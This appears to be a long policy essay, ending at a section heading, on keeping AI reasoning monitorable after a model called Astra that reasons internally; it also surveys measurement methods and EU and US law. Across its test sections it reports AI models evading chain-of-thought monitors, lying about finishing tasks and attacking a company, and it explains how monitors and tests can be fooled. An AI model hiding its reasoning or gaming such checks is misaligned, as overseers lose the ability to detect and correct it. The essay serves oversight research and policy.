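Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Greenblatt had helped investigate a July incident in which several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face, and the investigators relied heavily on the models' chains of thought. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several of the experts in Kahn's article worried more about the precedent than about Astra, since other companies could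 copy the technique and take it further.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's leading model in 2023. He added that monitoring was getting harder, but for reasons that didn't depend on architecture. He didn't deny that Astra used recurrence. The reply reassured some critics, including Thomas Larsen of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, who called it great news. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the episode, collects these reactions.

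Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to test and report how well people can monitor their models.

### What OpenAI's own tests found

OpenAI's test results, published in Astra's system card on 3 September, showed that Astra's chain of thought contained less evidence of misbehaviour than that of earlier models, mainly because Astra wrote less. When Astra had information about a monitor, it sometimes shortened its reasoning enough to evade detection if the monitor had access only to the chain of thought. Monitors that also had access to its actions still worked reliably. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning inside unrelated text when a task required it to reason in writing.

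OpenAI also measured controllability, which is how well a model can shape its chain of thought on request. A model that can do this could also disguise its reasoning, so a high score is a bad sign. When the chain of thought ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking managed this 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that Astra could do maths problems that take a person about 30 minutes without writing out any steps. *Astra is hard to monitor* gives five to nine minutes as the figure expected from Astra's general ability. The institute warned that some test problems may have leaked into Astra's training data, which would inflate the result.

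OpenAI wrote that if later models declined as much, it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It promised not to let monitoring decline beyond a limit without new ways to show that its models are safe, but did not specify the limit.

It is unclear how much of the decline recurrent depth caused. OpenAI's researchers blamed Astra's jump in intelligence, while *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop was too large for that to explain all of it. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that getting better at predicting text makes models better at reasoning without written steps, as do some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, can increase controllability, as can training on text from other models. The researchers, who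 include Pachocki, expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. If they are right, banning recurrent depth would slow the decline but not stop it.

### What customers inherit

A change in a general-purpose model also affects other products that use it. OpenAI's voice system GPT-Live, for example, can use Astra as the background model that handles its hard questions. If Astra needs fewer written steps to answer them, a monitor has less to read, even though the caller is willing to wait.

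A lender or a hospital safety team would lose something similar. Either could wait minutes for a model to write out its reasons, and could keep the text for months. Customers can often ask for more reasoning effort, but they can't remove loops from the model or make it write down a step it no longer needs to write. Most OpenAI customers already can't read the full chain of thought, so they depend on the company's monitors, which would also have less text to check.

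The effect can also spread to smaller models, because developers often train them on a larger model's output. A small model with an ordinary design could learn habits, including ways of hiding information in its text, from a larger one that reasons internally. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) therefore suggests that companies disclose when they train one model on the output of another that can do much more hidden reasoning.

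### Counting opaque serial depth

Pachocki's reply relied on opaque serial depth, the number of steps in a row that a model can take without writing anything readable. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) gives a small example in which the steps can be counted by hand.

Each operation may combine at most two numbers, and operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers therefore takes two steps, one to add them in pairs and one to add the two results. The example network has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. The hidden neurons then replace any negative total with zero.

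| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | Replace negatives | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

Running the network's second hidden layer twice would be a simple example of recurrent depth. It would raise the total from 9 to 13 without adding any weights.

The same method gives a depth of at most 4,490 for Google's Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B. The larger model has about 27 times as many parameters but only 2.6 times the depth. Sheffield and colleagues, from the non-profit Redwood Research, give an approximate formula for an ordinary transformer:

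depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ input length + 17)

Width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. Take a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and an input of 131,072 tokens. The logarithms are 13 and 17, so the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Here is how that changes with the design:

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| 60 layers, with written reasoning | 5,160 |
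| The same, but twice as wide | 5,400 |
| The same 60 layers, run twice per token | 10,320 |
| The same 60 layers, with 100 latent reasoning steps in a row | 516,000 |

Latent reasoning can multiply a model's depth a hundredfold, while making the model wider barely changes it. Depth is counted anew from each readable token, so the model in the first row can write thousands of tokens without increasing its depth.

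Sheffield and colleagues count text as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand. The developer must not have added outputs that lack a meaning people can understand, or trained the model to use words as a code for its internal states. A company can apply this test before it trains a model, so depth is useful for deciding what to build. But text that becomes garbled during ordinary training still counts as readable. Depth therefore limits how much a model can do between words, but it doesn't measure whether the words are clear or honest.

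Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 also offers limited reassurance, because it can be true even if Astra is a sharp break from the models just before it. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. Depth has grown so slowly in open models that doubling it would equal years of normal growth.

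A new architecture doesn't always make a model harder to monitor. Google's DiffusionGemma drafts a block of text all at once and revises it in rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found it about as easy to monitor as an ordinary Gemma model, although it wrote less. The researchers still suspect it sometimes does reasoning that doesn't appear in its text. They also note that it reasons in the usual order from one block to the next, which may have helped it on these tests.

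### What it costs to keep a model monitorable

To know whether a design has made a model harder to monitor, a developer needs a way to score it. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, built a large set of tests at OpenAI. The tests are of three types:

- An intervention test changes one thing in the input, such as adding a hint, and checks whether the answer changes. The monitor then has to tell whether the hint influenced the model.
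- A process test uses a problem with only a few known routes to the answer. One asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, and has three accepted solutions, each using a different part of relativity. If the model gets it right, the monitor looks for one of those solutions in its reasoning.
- An outcome-property test uses a task whose result reveals what the model did. If an impossible coding task passes its checks, for example, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should find evidence of this.

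The score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches (the true positive rate) by the share of other cases that it leaves alone (the true negative rate). A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 95% of the honest work scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. Simple accuracy would be misleading, because if a model cheats 1% of the time, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

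Intervention tests need an adjustment because the model might have chosen the hinted answer anyway. If it picks that answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it, the hint accounts for at least 60 of every 85 matching answers, or 71%. Nobody can tell which answers those are, so a monitor receives the maximum detection score if it flags at least 71% of all matching answers.

Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers, and longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Monitoring failed most clearly when the model's tools didn't work but it claimed to have finished the task, probably because the model can tell such a simple lie without writing out any reasoning.

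To check whether the tests could also detect deliberate damage, the researchers rewarded one model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. The model mostly wrote less, later filling its chain of thought with single words such as "Weasel", and its score on the tests fell sharply.

The most useful result for a buyer is that a developer can replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model performs nearly as well and is much easier to monitor, but it uses more computation overall. This extra computation is the monitorability tax.

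The tax also includes time. Suppose the large model writes 100 tokens at 100 per second, and the small one writes 1,000 tokens at 250 per second. The small model then takes four seconds to answer instead of one. A loan applicant wouldn't notice the extra three seconds, but a caller would, and a car travelling at 100 km/h would cover 83 metres in that time. So this option suits uses that can tolerate a delay, which are also the uses where someone has time to read the result.

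Another option is to ask the model follow-up questions and also show the monitor the reasoning it produces in response. This improved scores in many of the tests. The new reasoning comes after the decision, so it helps an investigator more than someone trying to stop a fast action.

These results come from models such as GPT-5 and o3, which are more than a year old. At the time, Guan and colleagues found that more reinforcement learning did not noticeably reduce monitorability. With Astra, OpenAI found that controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with its earlier models. Using a smaller model may also become less useful if small models learn to do more without writing it down.

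### Monitoring a model that doesn't write

If developers do move reasoning out of text, overseers might still be able to monitor it by reading the model's internal numbers. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested this with four versions of a small language model. One answered directly, one wrote out its steps, and two reasoned in internal vectors, using the CODI and SIM-CoT methods.

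The researchers gave each model questions with and without a hint containing the correct answer, such as a user saying they thought the answer was 1020. Some versions initially ignored the hint, so the researchers trained all of them to rely on it. A monitor then had to judge, from only the case with the hint, whether the hint had changed the model's answer.

One kind of monitor was a language model trained to read text. For the two models that reasoned in vectors, the text came from a logit lens, a method that converts an internal state into the words it most resembles. The other kind was a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal numbers as it gave its answer. These are the scores on questions from datasets the monitors hadn't trained on, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

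| How the model reasons | Maths, text | Maths, probe | General questions, text | General questions, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Vectors (CODI) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Vectors (SIM-CoT) | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| No reasoning | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

How easily the monitor could detect reliance on the hint depended more on the type of question than on the type of reasoning. In maths, the model's answer contradicted its last written step 79% of the time when it relied on the hint, compared with 4% when it didn't, and the monitor could spot that mismatch. On general questions, the model could usually write plausible support for whatever answer the hint suggested, so the text contained less evidence of the hint's influence. Access to the model's internals also helped the monitor in most cases, whichever way the model reasoned.

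This is evidence that some oversight remains possible without the text. It also suggests a way to monitor some fast systems, since a probe uses numbers the model has already computed, without waiting for it to write a sentence. Alibaba's streaming moderation guard already does something similar by turning its internal state into a safety score.

But the experiment is far from a test of Astra. All four versions came from Llama 3.2 1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, and none used recurrent depth. The researchers tested only one behaviour, which they had trained into the models. They also warn that training a model against a probe can teach it to evade the probe.

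A probe also has to learn from labelled examples of the behaviour it is meant to find. Investigators working out what the models had done in the Hugging Face incident could learn things from the text that they hadn't known to look for. With probes alone, they could have checked only for behaviours on a prepared list.

Translating the vectors into words might solve this, but the translations were poor. SIM-CoT trains a decoder to turn each internal step into text. On general questions, the decoder produced the same uninformative phrase beginning with "People" every time. Its maths translations often contained numbers from the calculation, but the text was noisy and repetitive. Even a fluent translation could be wrong, as Fast-ThinkAct's developers found with the verbalizer for their robot model.

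### What researchers and companies propose

Korbak and colleagues made the mildest proposal, in 2025. They asked developers to test monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and take them into account when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. OpenAI published Astra's results. But the proposal set no minimum score, so a company could report a serious decline and still release the model.

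Publishing results has become easier since April, when Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of OpenAI's test data and the code for scoring it in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026). At least one other developer has used their methods. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam did about as well on the process tests as GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model of similar size, at similar output lengths. Matching the length matters because a model that writes more usually looks more monitorable.

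Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published nine days after the news about Astra, asks for much more. Companies would:

1. regularly report the opaque serial depth of their leading models, including internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier
2. share evidence about how well people can monitor those models, and let outside experts see the unedited results and run their own tests
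3. publish a policy on which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would show that one is safe, and how they weigh performance against monitorability

The outside experts could interview employees instead of seeing the architecture, and employees would have a way to report false statements to the experts. A company could protect its secrets further by reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's, such as "twice Gemma 3 27B". This would have made Pachocki's claim much easier to check.

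Redwood's tests would also be more demanding. Testers would instruct a model to carry out a forbidden side task without a monitor noticing, and then train it to get better at this. Without that training, a model might pass only because it hadn't tried to hide the task. The scheme's weakness is that it requires openness but sets no limit on depth, so a company could report everything and still build a model that reasons entirely in vectors.

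Delaney, Guest and Araujo argue in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that all developers might be better off if they kept their models readable, but each has a reason not to if readable models cost more to run. How strong an agreement they need depends on the size of this extra cost, the "monitorability tax," compared with the benefit to society. Voluntary promises may be enough if the tax is small, but companies would break them if it is large, and governments might then need domestic rules or an international agreement. In either case, the paper recommends that developers publish test results, governments prepare ways to verify compliance, and researchers work on monitoring for models that don't reason in words.

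A company that sells teams of AI agents could give up a lot of performance by keeping the agents' messages in English. *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* (Scribner, 2026) cites a July study of experimental agents that communicated in vectors. Compared with agents that used text, they finished tasks four times as fast, generated 71% to 84% fewer tokens, and were up to 14.6% more accurate.

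Scribner reports that Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI prohibits the company's models from using neuralese, either to reason or to communicate with other AI systems. On 8 December, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that leading developers were building models that increasingly reason internally, but he did not name any of the models or say how common this was. The prohibition is the strictest of these proposals, but it covers only Microsoft's own models, and the company could revise the draft.

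| Proposal | Main demand | Who checks | Limit on hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | Test, publish and consider the results | The developer | None |
| Redwood Research | Report depth, evidence and policy | Outside experts | The developer sets its own policy |
| Delaney and colleagues | Match the agreement to the tax | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |
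| Microsoft's draft code | No neuralese in its own models | Microsoft | Complete ban |

Several people at OpenAI have also called for a shared commitment. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) argues for mandatory safety standards that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. OpenAI could start by publishing the limit it mentions in Astra's system card.

### Whether one norm can cover every use

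A norm that required every AI system to write its reasons before acting would fail in the fastest uses. An exchange would reject a trading firm's order as too late, and a robot would not finish writing before its hand had to close. The norm would also forbid systems that work well without writing reasons, such as Viz.ai's stroke software.

A limit on opaque serial depth would be easier to apply widely, because small networks would fall below it. Figure AI's balance controller, System 0, has 10 million parameters. The company hasn't published the controller's structure, but ten plain layers of 1,000 neurons each would have about that many parameters. Each layer would take one step to multiply, ten to add 1,000 numbers and one for the activation. The whole network would therefore have a depth of about 120, while Gemma 3 27B is nearly a hundred times as deep.

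But a system can stay within this depth limit and still be unreadable. Xiaomi's OneVL reasons in vectors in a single step, and the robot model DualCoT-VLA in a single pass, so neither needs the long chains of hidden steps that the limit would prevent. TikTok's video moderation model answers in one token. The limit would restrict how much hidden planning these systems could do, but a crash investigator or a banned user still couldn't read the reasons for a decision.

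The measure also has technical flaws. Sheffield and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, gets a high depth score because it runs long sequences of very small calculations, which they don't consider worrying. A fixed limit could penalise a harmless design like this, or tempt developers to lower the score without reducing hidden reasoning.

General-purpose models and narrow, fast systems therefore probably need different rules. Developers could limit hidden depth in general-purpose models and publish monitorability tests for them. For a narrow, fast system, it makes more sense to limit what it can do, test how it performs and log its actions.

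### An exemption for fast controllers

The case for exempting narrow controllers is strong. A trading chip or a balance network never had a chain of thought, so an exemption would give up nothing that people can now read. Even if a balance network wrote out its reasons, no one could read them in time to stop it. These systems also have a small set of possible actions, which engineers can limit strictly. A balance network can injure someone, but it can't write an email, copy itself to another server or plan a fraud.

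Redwood's proposal covers general-purpose models, meaning those that can do a variety of tasks such as maths, coding and writing. It excludes specialised image generators. A part attached to a general-purpose model can also be exempt if it only generates images and adds no other ability. By the same logic, a robot's action expert could be exempt, but the language model that plans its tasks would not be.

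The boundary is harder to draw in practice because many robots and cars now run on adapted language models. A driving model that outputs only a path looks narrow, but it may have kept much of the general knowledge of the model it came from. Its maker could also let it talk to passengers or book a parking space. If the exemption covered the whole car, those functions would be exempt too.

A developer could also claim that a general agent is a fast controller. GPT-Live's speaking model makes decisions many times a second, so its developer could reasonably argue that it can't write out each one. Suppose the developer then lets that model refund customers or change passwords, because passing the work to a slower model annoys callers. The model would still be fast, but it would be making decisions that someone might need to check. Coding agents don't have such short deadlines, but their customers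 also want them to be quicker and cheaper.

The techniques can also spread. Small research models used latent reasoning and recurrent depth before OpenAI built a leading model with loops. If car and robot makers make reasoning in vectors reliable, developers of general agents will be able to adopt it more easily. An exemption would let car and robot makers do that work, but a ban would make their systems slower and sometimes less accurate.

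These risks are a reason to base the exemption on what a system can do rather than how fast it has to act. An exempt system could be limited to a short, fixed list of outputs, with no access to general tools. It would send other systems only messages in a documented format, so that two general models couldn't pass vectors to each other through it.

It would also need a limit on internal memory. Suppose the balance network with a depth of 120 passed its final internal state back into its first layer at every step. Its depth would grow by 120 each time, and at 1,000 steps a second it would exceed the depth of Gemma 3 27B in about a tenth of a second. A small network like this still couldn't plan much, but a larger one with the same design could continue a line of reasoning for hours without writing any of it down. Under these conditions, a balance controller that carried over only a few documented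 measurements would qualify, but Astra would not, regardless of its speed.

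## What AI laws and bills require of a system's reasoning

A developer can drop a voluntary promise to keep its models' reasoning readable, but if it breaks a law it can be fined or lose access to a market. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the laws on advanced models in California, New York and Illinois clearly require a system to reason in words, so a system with no readable reasoning could probably comply with all of them. A draft bill that members of Congress published this month could change that for the most advanced models, depending on how regulators used it.

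### Emergency triage under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists many of these, including systems for emergency patient triage and credit scoring. It doesn't list trading or content moderation, and the Act leaves road vehicles mostly to EU vehicle safety laws, so several of the fastest uses face none of these duties.

Suppose a patient with chest pain arrives at a hospital at 2:05 pm. A program that writes no reasoning assigns them level 3 of 5, the nurse accepts this, and the patient later collapses in the waiting room. This is how the hospital and the developer could meet the four most relevant duties:

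| Article | What it requires | What could be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | An automatic log of relevant events | "2:05 pm, level 3, software version 4.2, accepted by nurse" |
| 13 | Information that lets the hospital interpret the output | A manual that explains the levels, the program's accuracy and the patients it handles badly |
| 14 | A person who can oversee the system effectively | A trained nurse who can change the level or stop using the program |
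| 86 | An explanation for the patient on request | A letter saying that the program suggested level 3, mainly because of a normal pulse and blood pressure, and that the nurse agreed |

The log in this example would not be much use to an investigator, who would need the patient's pulse, blood pressure and symptoms to rerun the case. Article 12 requires the log to help people spot risks and monitor the system, but it doesn't list what a triage log must contain. But if a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, its logs must include the input that led to a match. Developers and hospitals generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. If a triage system did write a chain of thought, Article 12 doesn't clearly require anyone to store it.

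A court might read Articles 13 and 14 more strictly. Article 13 requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output", and the deployer here is the hospital. A judge could decide that a nurse who sees only a "3" can't interpret it and so can't oversee the system effectively. But the developer would have a good reply, because the Act requires information that helps explain an output only "where applicable". The developer could also use an attribution method such as SHAP to show the two or three factors that raised or lowered the score. A busy nurse would probably find these more useful than a chain of thought, though the Act has no test for whether the factors shown match what the program did.

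Article 86 gives the patient a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the program's role and the main elements of the decision. The hospital has to provide them, though it may know little about how the model works. If it uses an OpenAI model, for instance, it usually can't read the full chain of thought, so it couldn't include that in the letter even if the model had written one. The hospital can also prepare the explanation weeks after the decision, as lenders do.

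These duties on triage software don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. For other high-risk systems, mainly AI in products that already need safety approval, the duties start in August 2028. Triage software can belong to both groups because it can also be a medical device, so a careful developer would prepare for the earlier date. A patient probably can't rely on Article 86 before that date either, because the rules that classify triage software as high-risk also start then.

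The delay left the Act's duties largely unchanged. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and complains that the changes are more cosmetic than real. For readable reasoning, the main problem is that the Act's wording lacks detail. Technical standards could still require triage logs to include the inputs, the model version and any reasoning text, which would help investigators far more than the current wording does.

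### What the EU code says about chains of thought

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and stricter ones for those powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", such as helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

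The code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, mentions chains of thought several times, though it never uses the word "monitorability". These are the main passages:

| Part of the code | Its words | What they apply to |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 3.5 | "hidden chains-of-thought" | One of 11 examples of what a developer might monitor after release |
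| Measure 3.5 | "if available" | The chains of thought that a developer must show outside evaluators |
| Measure 5.1 | "achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning" | An example of a safety measure |
| Measure 7.5 | "if the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans" | An example of what to report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models |
| Glossary | "legible by evaluators" | Reasoning text that can help show a test is sound |

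Because the code requires developers to hand over a chain of thought only "if available", a developer whose model reasons entirely in vectors can comply without providing one. The developer may have to give evaluators access to the model's internal numbers instead, but only "as appropriate".

Measure 7.5 is more useful. Its examples of what to report include new architectures that substantially improve a model's abilities or efficiency. A company that adopted recurrent depth for those reasons would therefore have good cause to tell the AI Office, and a decline in the model's readability would also be reportable. This covers part of what Redwood Research proposed in September, but the reports go to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary.

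A developer could try to avoid reporting a decline by reading "less legible" narrowly. Astra's chain of thought revealed less mainly because it was shorter, and a short text can still be legible. Under the code, however, companies are to interpret it in light of its purpose. That should rule out the narrow reading, because the example concerns information about whether safety measures work.

The code most affects a developer that relies on chain-of-thought monitoring to argue that its model is safe. That developer has to test how well the monitoring works and state the conditions under which its safety argument would fail. If the model later becomes much harder to monitor, the developer has to redo its risk assessment and may continue only if it finds the risks acceptable, by criteria it sets itself. A developer that based its argument on something else from the start, such as limits on the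 model's access to tools, would have less to redo.

Another weakness is that a developer can comply with the rules on serious incidents without ever finding out why its model acted. After a major cyberattack involving its model, a developer has five days to send a first report, and its final report has to analyse the root cause. Investigators of the Hugging Face incident in July relied heavily on the models' chains of thought for this analysis. A developer without readable reasoning has to do its best with other evidence.

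Companies can comply with the Act without following the code, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls. So the AI Office could investigate a hard-to-monitor model whether or not its developer follows the code, but it would have to show that the developer had failed to manage a systemic risk. The lead drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face these rules, so the rules would affect most makers of robots, cars and triage tools only through the general-purpose models they buy.

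### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) gives its aim as "to create more transparency", which here means transparency about companies' safety practices. The act doesn't require a model's reasoning to be readable, and a developer can describe a model that reasons in vectors as easily as one that reasons in text.

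The law can still make a promise about readable reasoning enforceable. If OpenAI added to its framework the limit on declining monitorability that it mentioned in Astra's system card, and then broke that promise, California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But OpenAI could remove the promise by publishing the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the framework. Anthropic has one document for complying with SB 53 and a separate voluntary safety policy, which can go further than the law. Separating legal duties from goals this way is sensible, but if a company's promise to preserve readable reasoning appeared only in the voluntary policy, breaking it wouldn't by itself violate the duty to follow the framework.

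The part of SB 53 that comes closest to covering monitorability is its definition of a critical safety incident. The definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a substantially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Developers can only report deception they detect, so if a model stops writing down its plans, its developer may have fewer incidents to report even if the model deceives it just as often.

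The law also concerns only very large harms. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). This could result from a cyberattack by a model with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". That phrase describes a type of disaster and doesn't create a general duty to supervise models. Harm to one patient from a triage program would be far below the threshold, whether or not anyone could read the program's reasoning.

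New York and Illinois have followed California's approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says all three laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A model with no readable reasoning could probably comply with all three. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California's deadline depends on the incident's severity, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A shorter deadline doesn't make the cause of an incident easier to find.

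Outsiders also have trouble checking what companies report. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a more favourable report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that AI changes so quickly that lawmakers could easily choose the wrong rules, and that disclosure gives them evidence for better ones. It agrees that California needs to get better at evaluating models and checking what companies say.

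### Three bills in Congress

Federal law could go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals: the SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House; the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff; and a revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

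| | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main control | Government safety standards, with power to block a release | A licence before release | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| Power that could reach readable reasoning | Safety standards and required levels of human oversight | Refusing a licence | Blocking a model as dangerous |

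The SAFE draft has the clearest route to regulating how models reason. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to stop AI systems from doing AI research entirely on their own. If a company had thousands of AI agents designing its next model and sending each other vectors that no employee could read, CAISI could reasonably decide that the work lacked meaningful human oversight and require the agents to write to each other in English.

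But the quoted words don't mention text, architecture or monitorability, so a company could argue that having a person approve each experiment is enough. If one employee approved 500 experiments in an eight-hour day, they would have less than a minute for each. CAISI would have to specify what the person needs to understand, and it might decide that test results are sufficient. The quoted words also appear alongside powers to limit how fast capabilities grow, which suggests they concern the development of new models more than a bank's loan decisions or a robot's movements.

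CAISI could instead use the draft's safety standards to set a minimum monitorability score, and its evaluators could check a model's score before a company used it internally or sold it. This would apply more directly to a model like Astra. The draft would also make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models.

MONITOR and FRONTIER offer less direct ways to require readable reasoning. A regulator that can refuse licences might refuse one to a model whose reasoning testers couldn't follow, but only if the licensing criteria allowed it. Under FRONTIER, the regulator would probably have to show that the model was dangerous, and being hard to monitor doesn't prove that.

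None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The SAFE sponsors published an outline on 19 November and the text on 2 December, but they have not yet formally introduced it. Representative Sara Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws in her office's press release on the outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A new Congress begins in January, so MONITOR and FRONTIER will need to be reintroduced unless they pass first. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September.

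Most of SAFE's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If the president signed it in March 2027, they would apply from September 2028, two years after Astra's release. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to stop a model almost immediately, but those orders are for serious danger, not a gradual decline in readability.

### Three ways to write a rule

Lawmakers who wanted to preserve readable reasoning could require a system to write its reasoning, require it to pass a monitorability test, or require its developer to disclose how it reasons. A company could comply with any of these without making its system easier to oversee:

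| Rule | Could a system with no readable reasoning comply? | How to comply without better oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Write reasoning text | No, if the text must influence the decision | Produce text that has no effect on the decision |
| Pass a monitorability test | Possibly, if a monitor may read its internal numbers | Do well on the test and worse in real use |
| Disclose how the system reasons | Yes | Report honestly that nobody can follow it |

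A requirement to write text is the easiest to understand and probably the easiest to evade. A developer could have the model decide first and write a plausible explanation afterward, as TacitVLA can for a robot. Platforms already do something similar under the EU's Digital Services Act by sending users standard sentences. The rule could require the text to influence the decision, but an inspector would then have to change the text and see whether the decision changed. Even passing this test wouldn't prove that the model follows the meaning of the words, since the driving model ORION braked just as hard for nonsense.

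This rule is also most burdensome when time is short. A driving model that spends 70 of its 99 milliseconds writing would have to keep doing so even if the text had little effect on the steering. A developer with plenty of time could easily meet the rule with a few vague sentences.

A test is better because it measures whether a monitor can detect bad behaviour. It also leaves developers free to find other methods, such as probes that read a model's internal numbers. But the details matter. Suppose a regulator used the score that Guan and colleagues developed at OpenAI, where 1 is perfect, and required an average of 0.8 over ten tests. A model that scored 0.9 on nine of them and 0.1 on the tenth would pass:

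(9 × 0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 10 = 0.82

If the tenth test checked whether the model lied about finishing a task, the regulator would have approved a model that could lie with little chance of detection. Requiring a minimum score on each test would prevent this.

A developer could also submit its model for testing at a high reasoning setting and sell it mainly at a low one, where it would usually be harder to monitor, or train the model on the published tests. To prevent this, the regulator would have to test the settings that customers use and keep some of its questions secret. The government evaluators in the SAFE draft would be well placed to do this because they would work inside the companies.

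Disclosure is the weakest rule but the easiest to introduce. It is weak because a company could disclose that its new model was ten times as deep as the last one and that monitors caught half as much misbehaviour, and still sell it. But a hospital or bank could use that information to choose another supplier, and employees could report a company that lied. The rule would also work for small, fast systems, whose makers could state in one sentence that the systems produce no readable reasoning and keep an action log instead.

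For general-purpose models, requiring developers to disclose monitorability scores could help regulators set a minimum score later. Nobody yet knows what minimum would be safe, and regulators who chose one now might ban a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. If developers had to publish scores from the same tests for each new model, regulators could compare those scores with the incidents that monitors caught or missed. The EU could start with the first update to the code, which would be due in mid-2027 under the chairs' recommendation to update it about every two years. That update could require a monitorability score in every model report, whether or not the model writes a chain of thought.

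## Public purchasing, with air defence as the hard case

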